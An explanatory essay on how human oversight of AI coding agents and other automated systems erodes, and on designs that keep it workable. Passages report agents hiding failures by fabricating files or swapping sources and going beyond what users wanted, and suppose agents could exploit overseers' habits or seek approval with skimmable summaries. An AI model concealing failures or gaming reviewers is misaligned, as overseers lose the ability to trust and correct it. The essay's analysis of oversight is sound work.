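Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked a person to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people accepted 93 per cent of these requests in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they accepted 97 per cent by August.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 500 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8 per cent of all requests. To find out whether reviewers catch harmful requests, experimenters have to plant some and see who refuses them.

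Anthropic tested whether people reviewing requests would refuse a dangerous one. Its 1,053 paid testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak for the rival coding tool Cursor, likewise reports that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

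The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so working developers may do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic was also using the result to explain why it was replacing approval requests with an automatic check. Even so, real users seem to find the requests a nuisance. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off entirely, and by June 2026 about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to approve some commands in advance.

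Claude Code can set out a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. Users probably reject many plans only because they wanted something else, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But a plan covers the whole job at once, and a user who dislikes it has lost little time waiting for it. Reading one plan is also far less work than reading the hundreds of requests that may follow.

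Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with its agents, reports that experienced users let Claude Code act without asking more often than new users do. They also interrupt it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They have moved from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Anthropic acknowledges that some may simply have changed a default setting they disliked. The interruptions suggest that these users are paying attention, but do not show how many mistakes they miss or whether they step in soon enough. Monitoring also gets harder with more agents, and the Bun translation had 64 running at once.

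### When work moves on during the decision

Better summaries might let one person follow many agents. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a team of AI agents, also called Relic, that builds software and adopts rules for its own work, such as requiring a second agent to review certain changes. Four co-authors who had neither designed nor built the system used two versions of it.

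In the first version, each person had an AI assistant but still had to make sense of the team's internal records of tasks, reviews, rules and evidence. In the second, the assistant summarised the situation, raised only matters that needed a human decision, and supplied the evidence on request. The second version was consistently easier to follow.

However, it did not give people enough time. The agents kept working while someone read a summary and thought about it. Sometimes another agent with the necessary authority settled the matter before the person answered. The person could pause the whole team, but the team then moved only as fast as that person could decide.

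This is weak evidence, because there were only four participants, all of them co-authors, and Du and colleagues took no measurements, so it doesn't show how often decisions came too late. But it does show a problem that better displays cannot solve. Lermen worried that summaries would leave out something important, whereas these participants understood the situation and were still too slow.

Du and colleagues list several things a team could do while it waits for a person to reply. It could hold back only the actions that nobody can undo, slow down some of the work, set a deadline for the reply, or let another authorised member go ahead once the deadline passes. Under the last option, silence counts as consent, so a reviewer with more requests than time would approve by default everything they had not reached. Silence counts as refusal under the weapons hold that Oktenli proposes.

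### AI reviewers and the errors they share

AI systems can read as fast as other AI systems write. In the Bun translation, at least two reviewing copies of Claude examined every line. Each saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but it handed a block of memory to another component to close later and then released the memory immediately. A reviewing copy pointed out that the component would still be using the memory and would later release it a second time.

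Automatic checks are also unaffected by fatigue. Anthropic ran its own on the commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, regardless of session length. The check is less reliable than that figure may suggest. In March, an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic said that switching to the automatic check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks each action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

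The experiment also shows that a tired human adds little to an automatic check. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only six, or about 5 per cent, of the 116 that it let through. The other 110 got past both. If people and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

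Copies of one model are likely to overlap more than this, because they have the same training. Suppose every copy misses a share *s* of all faults, and each copy separately misses a fraction *m* of the rest. With *n* reviewers:

*Share of faults missed = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ*

Suppose all reviewers miss the same 10 per cent of faults (*s*), and each independently misses 11 per cent of the rest (*m*). One reviewer then misses about 20 per cent of all faults, two together miss about 11 per cent, and a hundred still miss 10 per cent. If each reviewer's 20 per cent were fully independent, two together would miss only 4 per cent. A company that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the faults that two reviewers miss by almost two-thirds.

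The shared weakness matters most when it also affects the agent that did the work. If an agent wrongly believes that two similar-looking lines do the same thing, a reviewer with the same belief will approve the translation. Most of Bun's 19 known faults involved lines that looked alike but behaved differently. These faults are consistent with a shared weakness but don't prove one, since the tests missed them too.

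Several things can reduce *s*. Reviewers can work from different information than the writer had, as Bun's did. A model from another company might make different mistakes, although companies train on much of the same public text. Tests and machine-checked proofs don't depend on a model's opinion. To measure *s*, a company would have to plant known faults in its agents' work and count the ones that no reviewer caught.

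### Two months to notice

Some mistakes by agents go unnoticed for far longer than a review would take. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September.

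Each delay includes the time the company took to tell anyone, so the company may have noticed the mistake sooner. Still, these delays are weeks or months, compared with seconds for a missile crew and 45 minutes at Knight Capital. The known cases may understate the problem because they exclude mistakes that nobody has found.

The direct harm was small in both cases. The police had marked the tip as spam, and Australia's prime minister described the direct effects of the breach as minor. A similar delay inside a research programme could do much more harm. A fault in training code that went unnoticed for two months could affect two-thirds of a three-month training run, and the resulting model might then help build the next one.

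### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far companies have automated their research and the effects of that automation. For oversight, it focuses on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much people carry out. Capable reviewers don't close the gap if the company assigns them to other work.

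Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents can take over routine work and leave researchers more time for review. Agents also keep detailed logs, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff would not accept. But researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors in it. The table lists seven of the proposed measures relevant to oversight.

| Measure | What a company would record | Position in March 2026 |
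|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run, and how people oversaw it | Companies still had to choose the decisions and design surveys |
| Researchers' time | Time spent reviewing agents' work and on other tasks | Needed new tracking software |
| Permissions | What agents may do with and without human approval | Companies still had to collect this from their teams |
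| Faults in agents' work | Faults found, the kind of review each output had, and the time to discovery | Needed a way to label and track AI output |
| Subversion incidents | Real cases of agents sabotaging work or hiding misbehaviour | Some companies were starting to build detection tools |
| Planted sabotage | Share of staged attempts that a company's checks catch | Some related tests existed, but might not reflect real working conditions |
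| Misalignment tests | Deception, sabotage and cheating in controlled tests | Several companies already published results |

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies begin by collecting data on high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permissions, which is the easiest to collect. None of these measures is enough alone. For example, suppose staff review 500 of the 1,000 changes that agents make in a month, and a year later they review 1,000 of 10,000 in a month. The time they spend on review has doubled, but the share of changes they review has fallen from 50 to 10 per cent, and the number of unreviewed changes has risen from 500 to 9,000.

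The record of faults would be the most useful, because it measures results. A company would take a random sample of its agents' code changes, analyses and training logs, and note how people had reviewed each one. It would then record any faults, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If reviewed work had as many faults as unreviewed work of the same kind, the reviews would be achieving very little. This measure also takes the most effort. Researchers can disagree about what counts as a fault in a scientific analysis, many outputs are partly human and partly AI, and checks that catch human mistakes may miss the ones agents make.

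As of March 2026, companies mostly published information about their models. They commonly reported capability tests, several reported misalignment tests, and Anthropic included a staff survey about AI's usefulness in one model's report. There was little public information on how often AI errors escaped human review. Companies have reasons to keep such figures private, since the figures could expose research plans or embarrassing weaknesses. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the measures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

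A few later figures come close to what they asked for. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands resembles the planted-sabotage measure, but it tested paid outsiders using a commercial product, not the company's own researchers. Google DeepMind's count of the code changes people steered or corrected does not show how many of the agents' mistakes they caught.

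## Why human oversight is hard to put back

After Patriot crews wrongly shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force restored human approval of every shot with a single order. By contrast, US regulators were still preparing price bands for individual shares almost two years after the flash crash. Anthropic has replaced human approval of its coding agent's actions with an automatic check by default. How hard it is to put review back depends on lock-in, a state in which restoring human review takes far more money or effort than including it at the start would have. Lock-in has several causes, and removing one may leave the others in place.

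### When dropping review pays

Competition is the most familiar cause. Suppose two rival firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep human review, which slows them down. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two rival firms, A and B, can face a prisoner's dilemma when they decide whether to keep human review. For example, if B keeps review, A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would each have earned 3 by keeping it. A firm that then restores review alone earns 1 instead of 2, so neither can get back to 3 unless the other restores review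 too.

In this game, speed causes no errors that the firms have to pay for. If each firm pays 2 for the errors its own speed causes, the profits change:

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A drops review | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by keeping review, whether B keeps it (3 against 2) or drops it (1 against 0). Any charge above 1 has this effect, because without the charge a firm gains exactly 1 by dropping review in either case.

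The charge changes a firm's behaviour only if its managers expect to pay it. A fault that costs 200 and occurs on average once in 100 rounds costs an average of 2 a round. But a firm has about a 60 per cent chance of having no fault in its first 50 rounds, and its managers could easily conclude that speed costs nothing. Knight Capital's defective code was in its router for seven years before it caused the firm any loss.

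Trading has examples of both games. The race for microseconds resembles the game without an error charge, since investors bear much of the cost and a firm that slows down loses trades to faster rivals. The same pressure discourages checking. Sandberg recounts that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place 40 years earlier. Checking the message would have taken too long, and once the price was moving, even a trader who knew the tweet was about a past war could lose money by being the only one to act on that. A faulty order router is closer to the game with an error charge, because the firm pays for most of its own mistakes.

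In cyber response, the charge falls mainly on the defender, for the reasons Chismon gave. If the charge of 2 applies only to the defender, the attacker drops review and gets 4, while the defender keeps review and gets 1. The defender does better by automating only actions whose expected loss from errors is less than 1, such as isolating a single laptop.

The game applies better to decisions to attack than to close-range missile defence, which it fits poorly because the missile's speed limits the crew's time to decide whether or not the enemy reviews its own decisions. Still, a mistaken shot can kill the defender's own pilots, and in 2003 that harm was serious enough for the Air Force to bring human approval back.

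AI research currently looks more like the game without the charge. Some errors harm outsiders, such as the police force that received a false tip, and others may take months to appear. Sandberg cites a model in which teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. In the model, the race tends to produce unsafe AI, and the risk rises when teams can see one another's progress. Customers may add to the pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too heavily on AI.

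Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape the dilemma. Each can keep review for as long as the other does, and drop it for good if the other drops it. In the game without the charge, this works if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another, because the expected later losses from dropping review then at least equal the one-off gain of 1. But each firm has to know whether the other has kept review, which is hard for rivals to see because it takes place inside companies.

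### Opponents who adapt

Attackers change their methods to beat whatever defence is in place. Suppose intruders need eight hours to do serious damage and a security team needs two hours to respond. The team then automates its response, and the intruders adapt by cutting their time to 30 minutes. If the team goes back to human response, the two hours that used to be fast enough will now be too slow. A regulator can't order both sides to slow down, as it can order every exchange to pause at once, because criminals wouldn't comply.

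The intrusion times published by CrowdStrike and Mandiant are consistent with this pattern but do not prove it. Attackers have reason to be quick against human defenders too, and the sharp fall in the hand-off time Mandiant reports came mainly from a change in how criminal groups divide the work. In missile defence, the fast attack often came first, as with the Scud missiles of 1991.

AI research has no equivalent enemy, but Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agents themselves could adapt to their overseers. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. An agent that could predict which parts of its work a person would skip could hide its failures there. The research is evidence that agents conceal failures, but the idea that they will learn an overseer's habits is still conjecture.

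### Systems with no place for a person

If designers left out the display and the pause, engineers cannot restore oversight just by adding a screen. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. People can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, and that method may not be the one that works best. Restoring oversight may therefore mean changing how the system decides and giving up some of the performance that justified automating it.

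Automatic control can also hide the faults an overseer is looking for. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller can hold the level steady by letting in more liquid. An operator who sees only the level will get a normal reading until the leak is too large for the controller to offset.

AI agents leave plenty of records, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that these are long, arrive quickly and are spread across components that can change or disappear. An overseer may have no practical way to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Adding an approval button would not make that drift traceable.

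Fast systems also come to interact mainly with one another. Sandberg notes that engineers try to minimise requests to slow parts of a system, and a person is usually the slowest part. Once two programs are set up to answer each other within milliseconds, adding a person between them delays more than one decision. The waiting program may treat the late response as a failure or send its request elsewhere.

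Staffing and procedures then adjust to the pace. Suppose ten reviewers each read 20 changes a day, enough to cover the 200 changes their company makes. Agents raise the output to 5,000 changes a day, and other departments plan their products and deadlines around that. Reviewing every change would now require either 250 reviewers or a 96 per cent cut in output. Nobody had to decide whether review was worth hiring 240 more people, because output rose a few changes at a time.

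Railways show how long such arrangements can last. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the standard distance between the rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, to coal tramways near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that width and kept it for the first modern railways, although most engineers later favoured something broader. None of the original equipment is still in use, but the width survives because any new wheels or track must fit what is already there. A company that wants to slow down one stage of an automated process faces a similar problem, since the stages before and after it have to change too.

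### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that, ironically, more may depend on the human operator as a system becomes more advanced, even though the operator gets less practice. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes taking over when the system fails.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and repeatedly overcorrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong with the plant by then, so the job needs more skill than normal.

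The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do that.

This part of lock-in gets worse the longer a system has been automated. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their replacements don't have that experience. Patriot officers lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft in a similar way.

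Practice can slow the loss of manual skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that is impossible. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual at night unless managers were present, which suggests that some people will keep up a skill without being told to. Operators of the systems that fail least often may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job, but the cost of training them is hard to justify when the system so rarely fails.

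If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, even trained operators cannot confirm in real time that each decision is right. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called checking such decisions "an impossible task" for the human monitor. Her paper has no new experiment and relies on other researchers' studies of operators and attention, but Patriot's later history closely fits her argument.

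Mitchell and her co-authors, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who hand work to agents less often look for evidence or work out problems themselves, and so become worse at judging what the agents do. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, so if companies train their agents to win approval, the agents will produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and careful review will become even rarer.

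One objection is that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This difference will make it harder for people to adapt, but it doesn't show that they can't.

The paper's evidence for a lasting decline is limited. It is a review and an argument, with no new data. It cites an observational study of a possible loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy, but such a study cannot rule out other causes. It also cites a small study that recorded brain activity and found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is very different from measuring whether someone can spot a dangerous command. Some of the other evidence comes from blogs and a Reddit post, whose writers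 may not be typical.

The studies of software developers are more relevant. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits lead to weak review, but are not evidence that the developers used to review better.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence of a decline within a single session, since testers were less likely to refuse commands that came late in the session. Such fatigue may pass with rest, whereas lost skills have to be relearned. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted their agents more often than new users did, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline. Long sessions seem to tire overseers, and people probably lose skills they stop using, but supervising agents has not been shown to cause lasting harm by itself.

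### Supervisors in name only

Organisations sometimes keep a person in a process after that person has lost real influence over it. One reason, according to Bainbridge, is that the public will not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Liu and Xu argue that meaningful control requires people who understand the system, can intervene effectively and can answer for the result. A nominal supervisor has to answer for the result without understanding the system or being able to change the outcome.

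Oversight is harder to restore when a person approves actions without time to review them, because the approvals hide the lack of review. Each action has a named approver in the records, so an auditor may find nothing missing. After an accident, investigators can blame that person and leave the system as it was. Even a detailed record may not show that anyone was paying attention. Bainbridge observed that managers made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

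The military cases only partly support the idea that blaming a supervisor stops an organisation from repairing the system. An Army board recommended reprimanding an officer over the second Patriot shootdown. But after the Gettysburg fired on American jets, the Navy both relieved the captain and corrected faults in Aegis.

### Path dependence and Collingridge's dilemma

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). An early typewriter maker arranged the keys partly to stop the machine jamming, and when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, it used that layout from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. The layout became standard in the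 1890s, just as better machines were removing the original reason for it.

David attributed this to three conditions. The parts of the system had to fit together, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and people could not easily recover what they had invested in learning it. His account fits the lock-in that comes from connected programs and procedures better than it fits the loss of skills. Retraining typists cost more than changing typewriters, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. In an automated plant, the skilled people leave or fall out of practice, so engineers have less reason to keep the machine at a pace people can follow.

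*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how a worse technology can win when each one improves with use. In an example that Puffert reproduces, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer picks A because its current value is higher than B's starting value. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with the same number. Human review could lose in a similar way if companies gave it up while it was still clumsy and so never developed the tools to make it quick.

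Competition, however, can remove review whatever happened earlier. In the game without an error charge, a firm gains by dropping review from any starting point, so different early events would lead to the same result. History matters if each firm does best by copying the other. Suppose customers impose a charge of 2 on a firm that drops review while its rival keeps it. A firm that drops review alone then earns 2 instead of 4, so two firms that both keep review will continue to do so. But if both have already dropped it, neither gains by going back alone. A temporary rule that made both keep review could then have a permanent effect, but in the original game both firms would drop it again as soon as the rule expired.

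In *The social control of technology* (1980), Collingridge described a related problem of timing. Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only after people have deployed a technology widely and built it into social and economic life.

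The late half of this dilemma fits all four fields better than the early half. The Army learned what it needed to know about Patriot from Hawley's warning and earlier tests, years before the shootdowns, but did not act on it. Ignorance played a larger part in the flash crash, because no firm could have learned from testing its own software what would happen when many firms paused separately. Ignorance also matters in AI research, where companies still lack most of the measurements that would show how many faults get past their reviewers.

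### How much of lock-in is only cost

Collingridge argued that late control is costly and slow, not that it is impossible. The record in the four fields supports this, since people restored some oversight in at least three of them.

| Field | How machines outrun people | Main cause of lock-in | What people restored | What they did not restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Speed | Competition between firms | Shared halts, price bands and limits on orders | Human approval of each trade |
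| Air and missile defence | Speed | The speed of the attack, made worse by lost skills | Permission for each Patriot shot after the 2003 shootdowns | Time to judge a missile that appears at close range |
| Cyber response | Speed in an outbreak, volume in daily alerts | Attackers who adapt | Staged updates, with some choice for customers | Proper human review of every alert |
| AI research | Volume | Competition, and work planned around the agents' output | Little so far, mainly review of plans and selected changes | Human reading of most of what agents produce |

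The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that lock-in often traps people in a mistake. An early choice may last without doing any harm, or it may prove worse than an alternative that nobody could have recognised at the time. Neither is an avoidable error. A real failure requires a known better option that is worth the cost of switching. They think such failures rarely last, because people who can see the loss have a reason to fix it. On this view, a company is right to leave out review if restoring it would cost more than it would save.

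Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed David's account of the QWERTY keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Puffert writes that they showed the claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and that they cited studies putting its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent. If Dvorak's advantage is that small, typists may have kept QWERTY simply because switching was not worth the trouble.

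Financial markets are strong evidence for their view. Trading was as fast and competitive as any of the four fields, yet regulators and exchanges added halts, price bands and order limits without dismantling it. Taiwan's exchange replaced its whole method of trading on a single day. The change was towards continuous trading, but it showed that an exchange can change the rules for everyone at once. Nobody restored human approval of each trade, largely because people judged that full review was not worth the price, rather than because they were locked in. There is little sign that investors would pay for it, and even the race for speed costs them very little on each trade.

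That judgement is sound only if the people making it count everyone's costs. Puffert points out that the classification used by Liebowitz and Margolis doesn't account for winners and losers. A trading firm pays for its own reviewers, while other investors bear part of the harm when its software fails. Review can therefore be too expensive for the firm but worthwhile for everyone combined. The rules that followed the flash crash dealt with this by making all firms pay for controls.

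Markets also met the two conditions that, in Puffert's summary of their argument, prevent a bad outcome from lasting. People could foresee the effects of their choices, at least after the crash showed them the danger, and they could coordinate because regulators had authority over every exchange and broker in the country. Defenders against cyber attack can coordinate with one another but not with the attackers. A ship's crew cannot get more time to respond to an incoming missile, because that limit is physical and has little to do with earlier choices.

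AI research is closer to trading than to missile defence. A company can stop its agents for a week without immediate physical danger, so the main obstacle is what its rivals would do in the meantime. No single authority covers all of those rivals, and a company that paused alone would lose ground, like the firm that falls from 2 to 1. Its staff would also still have a backlog of everything the agents wrote before the pause.

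## Designing systems that can be stopped, slowed or undone

A company that automates a process can build in a point where people review the work, or add one later if problems appear. Suppose the review point costs 2 to build now and 30 to add later, when other programs and departments depend on the faster pace. If the company has a 20 per cent chance of needing it, then on average waiting costs 6 and building it now saves 4.

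*Average saving = chance of needing it × cost of adding it later − cost of building it now*

Building now is worthwhile if the chance is above 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent. The full 30 counts only if the company would pay it. If review were worth only 20 to the company, it would go without review and lose 20 instead, which cuts the average saving to 2. The chance is also a guess, and managers who ignore harm to outsiders will guess too low.

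The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more general reason to keep options open in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered wilderness that a developer could build on now or later, but that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will know more about the land's value later, building now has an extra drawback, because they won't be able to act on what they learn. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

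The same reasoning applies to a company that could permanently dismantle its manual process. Suppose this is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6, for an average gain of 2. If a trial would show which case applies, the company could go ahead only in the good one, for an average gain of 5, so dismantling now gives up an average of 3.

The option is not always worth its cost. It has no value if nobody will learn anything that could change the decision. For example, if the bad case gained 1 instead of losing 6, the company would dismantle the process whatever it learned. A trial would also be a mistake if delaying the benefits lost the company more than 3. If the review point in the first example cost 1 a year to maintain and nobody needed it for five years, building it early would cost 7, compared with an average of 6 for waiting. That money would be wasted if the staff who could use the review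 point had lost their skills by the time it was needed.

### Stopping on the total

An automatic stop on total exposure halts a system once the amount it has spent, lost or committed reaches a set limit. It can catch harm that builds up through small actions, which limits on single actions miss. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Later, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, an improved version lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A sensible limit on single sales would have allowed each metal cube sale, but a rule that closed the shop after $200 of losses would have ended the experiment early.

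A limit has to apply to the combined total for everything that can do the same harm. If 64 agents each have a limit of $1,000, together they can lose $64,000. The total also has to be up to date. If the counter had run four seconds behind at Knight Capital, a $2 million limit would have taken effect at about $12 million, given the average pace at which the firm's unwanted positions grew.

The main drawback of automatic limits is false alarms. If a system's daily exposure follows a bell curve, a limit two standard deviations above the average halts normal business about one day in 44, and a limit at three standard deviations about one day in 740. Real exposure usually has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the stops would be more frequent. Staff who face too many stops may raise the limit until it no longer protects anyone.

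A stop rule responds only to what it measures, which is a serious weakness against an opponent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes circuit breakers for military AI, triggered by an "escalation metric" that might combine the number of fighters, the spread of the fighting and the kinds of weapons in use. The paper concedes that an aggressor could achieve its goals while staying below the trigger. For example, if the rule trips when strikes rise by more than 50 per cent in a day, an army that increases them by 40 per cent a day never trips it, yet after a week is making more than ten times as many. Adding a limit on the number of strikes would close that gap but not others, such as a switch to a few much larger weapons.

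### A safe state to stop in

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. A train can brake and wait, but a car that stops suddenly in the fast lane may cause a crash. A trading program that buys one share and sells a related one to offset the risk leaves its owner exposed to that risk if it halts between the two orders. Designers therefore need a safe state, in which the system can wait without harm building up.

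One method is to group steps into what database engineers call transactions, in which either all the steps take effect or none do. The system then stops only between transactions. If each transaction takes ten minutes, this adds five minutes to the response delay on average and ten at worst, so smaller transactions are safer where the work allows them.

Some parts of a system may need to keep running in a safe state. The military proposal would pause attacks but leave surveillance on, so that commanders could see what was happening while they decided what to do. A safe state can also be workable for only a limited time. A hospital laboratory that disconnects its computers may manage on paper for a few hours but not for a month, so its staff need to know in advance how long they can work that way.

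Some systems have no safe state when one is most needed. Switching off a ship's gun, for example, leaves the crew in danger if a missile is on its way. AI training is much easier to stop, because engineers regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the latest one. A pause loses the work done since that copy and leaves the chips idle. This does little damage in itself, although the commercial cost of falling behind may be far larger.

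### Rate limits and budgets

A rate limit caps how many actions a system can take in a given time. It can raise the share of actions that people review without adding staff. A reviewer who checks 20 actions an hour covers 2 per cent of 1,000, but would cover 10 per cent if a limit held the system to 200. A rate limit also reduces how many actions a faulty system can take before someone stops it. If the faulty payment program described earlier could send only five payments a second instead of 50, it would send 1,000 wrong payments instead of 10,000 in the 200 seconds before staff stopped it.

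Rate limits have an even larger effect on faults that spread. If every machine vulnerable to the Slammer worm had been limited to contacting ten new addresses a second, instead of about 4,000, the worm's doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to about 57 minutes, slow enough for people to respond. If only half of the machines had been limited, the worm would still have doubled about every 17 seconds on the rest.

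A budget caps the total money, computing power or messages a system can use before a person grants more. The system can still do harm within its budget, but it cannot exceed that budget while people are away. Similarly, the EU's throttle on trading algorithms disables the system after a set number of repetitions until staff switch it back on. A budget that renews automatically only limits how fast the system uses resources, so harm can keep growing without human review.

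Both designs reduce output when demand is high. Engineers often soften a rate limit by letting unused allowance build up for busy periods, but a fault can then use it all at once. Neither design offers much protection against a single disastrous action, such as an agent deleting a company's only copy of its customer records, because that takes only one action and almost no money.

### Releasing a change in stages

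The first group in a staged rollout has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault strikes a fraction *q* of machines at random, the chance that at least one of *n* machines shows it is:

*Chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

| Machines in the first stage | Fault affects 1 in 100 | Fault affects 1 in 1,000 | Fault affects 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
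| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Engineers need about 3,000 machines in the first stage of an update's release to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one machine in 1,000. Those machines also need to resemble the ones later customers use, because a company that tests an update only on its own new laptops may learn nothing about how it will run on a hospital's old ones.

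Each stage of a rollout must last long enough for a fault to appear and for somebody to notice it. With five one-day stages, the last customers get the change four days after the first, which leaves them exposed for longer if it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Even a slow rollout can miss a fault that needs an unusual trigger, like the one in Knight's old code, which lay dormant for seven years. It can also miss faults that appear only when nearly everyone has the change. For example, one firm's trading program may be harmless until the other firms all use the same strategy.

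### Undoing a mistake, or committing later

Rollback works only if engineers have kept a sound earlier version and can still access the system to restore it. Knight Capital's earlier version contained the fault, and the computers that crashed in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage could not receive the correction. Storage costs also limit how far back a company can go. The median intrusion in Mandiant's data went undetected for 14 days, so in at least half of those cases, a company that kept backups for only a week would have no copy from before the break-in.

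Restoring a company's own files doesn't undo payments or e-mails that have already gone out. Designers can instead hold such actions for a set time, during which they can still be cancelled. The hold has to last at least as long as people take to notice a problem and respond.

If the payment program held each payment for ten minutes, staff who responded in 200 seconds could cancel all 10,000 wrong payments before any money moved. The program would still handle 50 payments a second. Each payment would arrive ten minutes later, and about 30,000 would be waiting at any moment.

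A hold is one of the least disruptive ways to give people time, because it delays results without reducing output. It suits wage payments, file deletions and software releases, where ten minutes rarely matters, but not a share trade whose price will have changed by then or a shot at an incoming missile. A hold also achieves nothing if nobody checks the action before it ends, and no practical hold would have covered the two months Anthropic took to find and report the false police tip.

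### Holding only the risky step

When an agent needs approval for one step, it can often continue with work that does not depend on the answer. For example, an agent might have 40 tasks of 15 minutes each, four of which need approval from a person who takes an hour to reply. If all work stops during each reply, the job takes 14 hours. If the agent always has other tasks to do while it waits, the job takes 10 hours. The saving disappears when most of the work depends on an early decision, or when the request comes at the end.

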